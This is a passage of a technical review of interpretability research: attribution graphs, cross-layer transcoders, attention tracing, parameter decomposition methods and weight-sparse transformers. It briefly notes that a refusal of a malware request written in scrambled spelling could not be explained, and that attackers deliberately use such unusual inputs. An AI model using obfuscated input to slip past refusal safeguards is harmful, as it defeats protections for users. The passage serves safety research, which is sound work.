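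### How well the graphs match the model

The published cases are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The hardest test of a replacement model is to run it without error terms. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model using the largest CLT, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. To exclude easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. Haiku's CLT had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model's CLT.

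Sometimes a graph contains too many error terms to explain the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The CLT's training data probably included little text like this. That is a problem for safety work because attackers deliberately use unusual inputs.

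Ameisen and colleagues also turned off features one at a time on 20 prompts (the paper doesn't specify the model) and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly. This makes the graph a good guide to which experiments are worth running.

A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences compounded over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for long chains of reasoning, which are usually what researchers want to understand.

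### Explaining attention

Frozen attention patterns cause a different kind of failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model retrieved information from there. Researchers had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

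Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which computes a score for how much one position should take from another:

score = x_q · W x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position receiving information, x_k is the residual stream at the position supplying it, and W is a fixed matrix. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, and researchers can look for the largest contributions.

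In the Sally example, some heads attended to "Sally" because of a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature on "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to positions with a "correct answer" feature, and adding this feature to a wrong option while suppressing it on the right one changed the model's answer. But error terms still hid much of how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

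The number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, so Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead. The extension also loses one of the original method's advantages, because effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and an edge may hold only for the prompt being traced.

The OpenMOSS group kept the transcoders and also replaced the attention layers with sparse units of the kind introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that builds these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes changing the model itself, through further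 training that made GPT-2's attention sparser. In one example, the graph then involved five attention heads instead of more than forty.

### Skipped steps

A CLT can also reproduce a model's activations correctly while misrepresenting how the model computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, shows this on a tiny network whose weights were set by hand, so its mechanism is known. The network takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer tests the two pairs and its second layer combines the results. A CLT trained on all 16 possible input combinations reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so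 a graph would show one step instead of the network's two.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. For each feature, the penalty depends on the length of all the vectors it writes, concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes the result of a later step than when a new feature represents that step.

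The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained similarly had roughly equal numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. But CLTs are supposed to merge repeated features into the earliest one, so some shift towards early layers would happen even if CLTs never skipped a real step.

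One commenter wanted to see the toy CLT fail on inputs outside the original 16, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. The post's defenders replied that two different mechanisms can produce the same output for every input, and that a CLT is meant to show which one the model uses. The commenter's standard seems sufficient for a safety audit, but these graphs would need far more testing on unusual inputs to meet it.

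The bias towards skipping steps does not undermine the Dallas result, because it can't explain why a Texas step appeared, and the California swap supports that step independently. The bias does make a missing step hard to interpret. For example, the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin might have intermediate steps that the CLT left out.

### Use by other researchers

The library *circuit-tracer*, released in May 2025, let outside researchers try the method on open models. It computes and displays graphs and lets users alter features. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, runs it in a browser. Training a CLT takes the most computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Neuronpedia later announced ready-made CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and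 a Gemma model.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a joint set of replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Separately, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* studied how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another, a mechanism other researchers had worked out in 2023. Goodfire thought the results validated cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), but saw hints of differences in how such replacements break a mechanism into parts.

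*DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to image generators, with median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 between graph and ablation effects, a little below Anthropic's figure. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives the structure of a graph to a classifier that predicts whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct, so no person has to interpret the graph. In February 2026 Anthropic listed attribution graphs among the methods it had experimented with in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

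### Counting characters

The most detailed study to grow out of this work, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), examines how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to track the line's length, infer the maximum from earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit. The team first tried probes and other interventions without a graph but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent separately. They then used the graph to identify which quantities to study.

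Ten features tracked the current character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55. These features were pieces of a simpler structure. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. Moving the activations along this curve changed where the model broke the line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the line is nearly full.

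Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of describing one curve as many separate features. The geometric description avoids it, but took researchers a lot of time and worked because character count is easy to measure. There is no obvious way to measure a concept like deception.

### Whether the features are needed

Feature labels can also mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two CLT features that both seemed to mean "green" and were active when they asked a model the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's strongest connections led to features for numerical web colour codes, and it did affect the answer when the question was about the code for green.

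They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features by how likely they were to change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also had information about each feature's connections. They had chosen difficult groups on purpose, but a label based on example texts is evidently poor evidence of what a feature does.

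Some of the features may not be necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons made a worse replacement model than transcoders did. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reproduced this in Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. But with a single trained linear correction added to each layer's output, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the layer outputs less accurately. Part of what transcoders learn to reconstruct apparently has little effect on the model's behaviour.

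Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the real MLP layer responds to small changes in its input.

Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. For 75.6 per cent of the two-word phrases tested, they had a feature that fired on the phrase, while almost no phrases had such a neuron. Some transcoders also gave more complete graphs. The study covers transcoders that replace one layer each, so it does not show how far neurons could replace a CLT. But it suggests that researchers should try neurons first, since they need no separate dictionary.

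## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

The features in an attribution graph still come from a separate network trained to imitate the model's layers. Some researchers at Apollo Research worked on the model's weights instead. Apollo's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) argued that decomposing activations will probably find features that explain the activations' statistics rather than the features the model uses in its computations.

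Suppose a model's activations vary with the colour and shape of an object. A dictionary could describe a red square with one feature for red and one for square, or with a single feature for red squares. Both descriptions fit the activations, and only the later weights determine which one the model uses. A reader commented on the LessWrong version of the post that this was suggestive but not a knockdown argument. The reply agreed and pointed out that the title's wording is only "may be doomed".

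### Three demands

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and splits it into a sum of components, θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. A component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can spread over many neurons, attention heads and layers. There are infinitely many ways to split a vector, and Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, made three demands to narrow them down:

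- The components must sum to the original weights.
- The network should need as few components as possible to reproduce its output on any one input.
- Each component should be as simple as possible, using few directions and few layers.

Without the third demand, the whole network could count as a single component. Braun and colleagues call the first demand "faithfulness", but it is much weaker than the usual meaning of the word, since even an arbitrary split of the weights meets it. They hope that components meeting all three demands are the network's real mechanisms. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold that fact, even if the component spans many layers, and deleting it should not change the network's output on a text about tax law.

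### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains a fixed number of components. For each batch of inputs, it runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then selects the components with the largest contributions, adds them up and runs the network again with only this sum, κ(x), as its weights. Training lowers three losses, one for each demand:

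- Sum: the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + … + P_C
- Few components: D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x))), the difference between the outputs of the original network and the reduced one
- Simplicity: Σ |λ|^p, with p between 0 and 1, over the singular values λ of the selected components' matrices

A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it uses, which equals the number of its nonzero singular values. The last loss pushes small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank.

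Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compressed five inputs into two dimensions and reconstructed them, using x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). W has two rows and five columns, so the columns have to overlap. When only the third input is active, Wx depends only on the third column, and the network hardly needs the other four. APD should therefore split W into five components, each containing a different column of W and zeros elsewhere.

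APD found all five, with almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but lengths about 11 per cent too short. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could not have found all five, because it gives at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

APD required too much memory for real models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the network's size. Researchers also have to estimate in advance roughly how many components an input uses. If the estimate is too high or too low, APD finds the wrong components, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Even the network with five inputs needed a special adjustment to how APD calculates contributions. Braun and colleagues concluded that APD was suitable only for toy models.

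### Random removal

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both the large components and the fixed number. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. This saves a lot of memory, because a 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840 numbers. But researchers have to group subcomponents afterwards to find any mechanism that spans several directions or layers.

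For each input, a small trained network predicts every subcomponent's causal importance, g, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2, the mask is 0.2 when r is 0, 0.6 when r is 0.5 and 1 when r is 1, so at least a fifth of the subcomponent always remains. The mask is always 1 if g is 1, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if g is 0. Training requires the masked network to give the same output as the original, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. A subcomponent should therefore keep a high g only if removing some of it would change the output.

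The random amounts matter because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only tested deleting all the unimportant subcomponents at once could classify both as unimportant. But with masks of 0.9 and 0.3, they add 4.5 and subtract 1.5, which changes the score by 3, so SPD would have to classify both as important.

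On the network with five inputs, SPD recovered the directions perfectly and the lengths to within 1 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a layer in the middle that passes its two dimensions on unchanged. SPD found the five columns plus two subcomponents for the new layer, and left its other subcomponents close to zero. APD failed on this network. SPD also handled a network that spread its computations over three MLP layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers.

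SPD also contradicted one of APD's published results. A toy network with 50 neurons had learned to compute 100 simple functions, and APD had split its output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD instead found a single block of rank 50 that the network used for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a badly chosen number of active components. This is plausible, but they had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, even for a network this small. SPD also split the block into roughly one piece per function when they set the penalty on g too high, but they could tell something was wrong because the reconstruction got worse.

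*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD to transformers. It made a subcomponent's importance depend on the surrounding tokens, since the same word can matter in one place and not in another. In a two-layer transformer trained to copy whatever had followed an earlier token, SPD recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six matrices analysed needed only one subcomponent each, while the sixth, which carried the identity of the copied token, needed 11.

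Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one direction in the first MLP layer made "golf" much less likely after "Tiger Woods", but the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete. With so little data, the decomposition can introduce new computations in weights that the two sentences don't use. They changed the training to discourage this, but two sentences are still weak evidence of where GPT-2 stores facts.

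### A whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its token embeddings. Its method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's random masks and adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible. These added masks can reduce a subcomponent only to the extent that VPD estimates it to be unimportant. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because otherwise a single rank-one subcomponent can combine two unrelated functions.

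The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Keeping only those subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. GPT-4 did about as badly with an SAE in just one layer, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

VPD avoided the feature splitting seen in SAEs, where more capacity produces narrower and narrower units. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, and VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the 10,000 above), whereas the number of features in transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. VPD also balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders with their standard training, but this advantage disappeared when they trained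 and tested the methods on the same objectives.

VPD decomposes attention in the same way as MLP layers, whereas circuit tracing with CLTs takes attention patterns as given. An attention score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, so researchers can remove one pair and see which part of the pattern disappears. In the model's second layer, one pair directed attention to the previous few tokens across several attention heads, so analyzing one head at a time would have split up this mechanism. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had very little effect.

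### How faithful is it?

The prompt "The princess lost her crown" shows why the damaging masks matter. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her" with the others switched off. They found six, of which four carried the information that a princess is female to the next position, and two recognised the verb and promoted a pronoun. This explanation is easy to follow, but the six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, and an accurate description of the model shouldn't predict the word better than the model does.

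When the optimiser could switch other subcomponents partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents were enough to produce the word, but the full model also has to suppress competing predictions. A search that accounted for the damaging masks kept 150 subcomponents, and "her" still had a probability of 0.443 under adversarial masking. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150. They suspect that a large share of published circuits have the same problem as the set of six, because researchers usually test a circuit by deleting everything else in one fixed way.

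VPD does not fully pass its own test either. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the optimiser could push the decomposed model's predictions from the original's, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. After 20 steps the divergence was 0.83. If the original were certain of the next token, the altered model would be giving that token a probability of about 44 per cent. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that guessed uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would score at most 10.8, so by then the altered model was confidently predicting different tokens from the original.

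Under VPD's definition, a decomposition is faithful if any set of subcomponents that includes the important ones reproduces the output. Read literally, that definition rules out this decomposition, as the result at 320 steps shows. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that it is less robust than they would like, but argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. Thousands of unused subcomponents each have a tiny effect on the output, and an optimiser can align these effects in a way that would almost never happen by chance. Random masks raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.84.

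This defence is harder to accept because no one knows how much robustness is enough. Researchers want robustness mainly because they hope to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains one sentence and another set explains a second, the network should still handle both sentences when it runs with the two sets together. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether the current decomposition is robust enough for this.

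The decomposition is already useful for small edits. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one subcomponent's output so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face, an example they chose because it looked easy. LoRA finetuning on 947 examples still worked better and had fewer side effects, much as simpler methods did in comparisons with SAEs.

### Tying weights to activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposed Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), a method that scales to larger models by using activations again. ASPD trains something like an SAE together with a weight decomposition, and each feature switches one rank-one weight component on or off. The features must reconstruct the model's activations, and the active components must reconstruct the weight matrix's output. By contrast, VPD scores its components by the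 model's final output, which gives a weak training signal when many layers separate a component from that output.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one weight matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

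| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, read as a weight decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD's components were distinguishable only at chance level in Gemma and barely above chance in Qwen. ASPD was also better for editing. In Qwen, removing the ASPD components most responsible for a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random components did, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

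This is good evidence that VPD, at least as Cao and colleagues trained it, does not yet work well on single matrices in larger models. It is weaker evidence that ASPD finds a model's mechanisms. ASPD leaves out the loss that makes components sum to the original weights and the training with partial removal. Cao and colleagues tried both and found mixed or harmful effects on their measures. But those measures concern how understandable and editable the components are, while the two losses were meant to make the decomposition faithful. Without them, ASPD is close to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues describe as a special case of their framework.

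The researchers also trained ASPD on all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for a circuit that others had mapped earlier. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. ASPD found components for most of the circuit's known steps, and removing one pair of components from the weights suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from the repeated name.

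### Training a model with few connections

OpenAI avoided the problem of decomposing a finished network by training one that was simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They kept all the weights at first and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in these models has a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

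Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, fixing everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

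1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

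Deleting the circuit also ruined the model's performance on the task. But the test of the circuit on its own, much like the test that the six "princess" subcomponents passed, removes everything else in only one way, here by fixing it at its average. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

A second circuit allowed a better test, because the explanation of how it works could be checked on inputs that nobody had used to find it. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

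Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

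They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse partners only on narrow kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.
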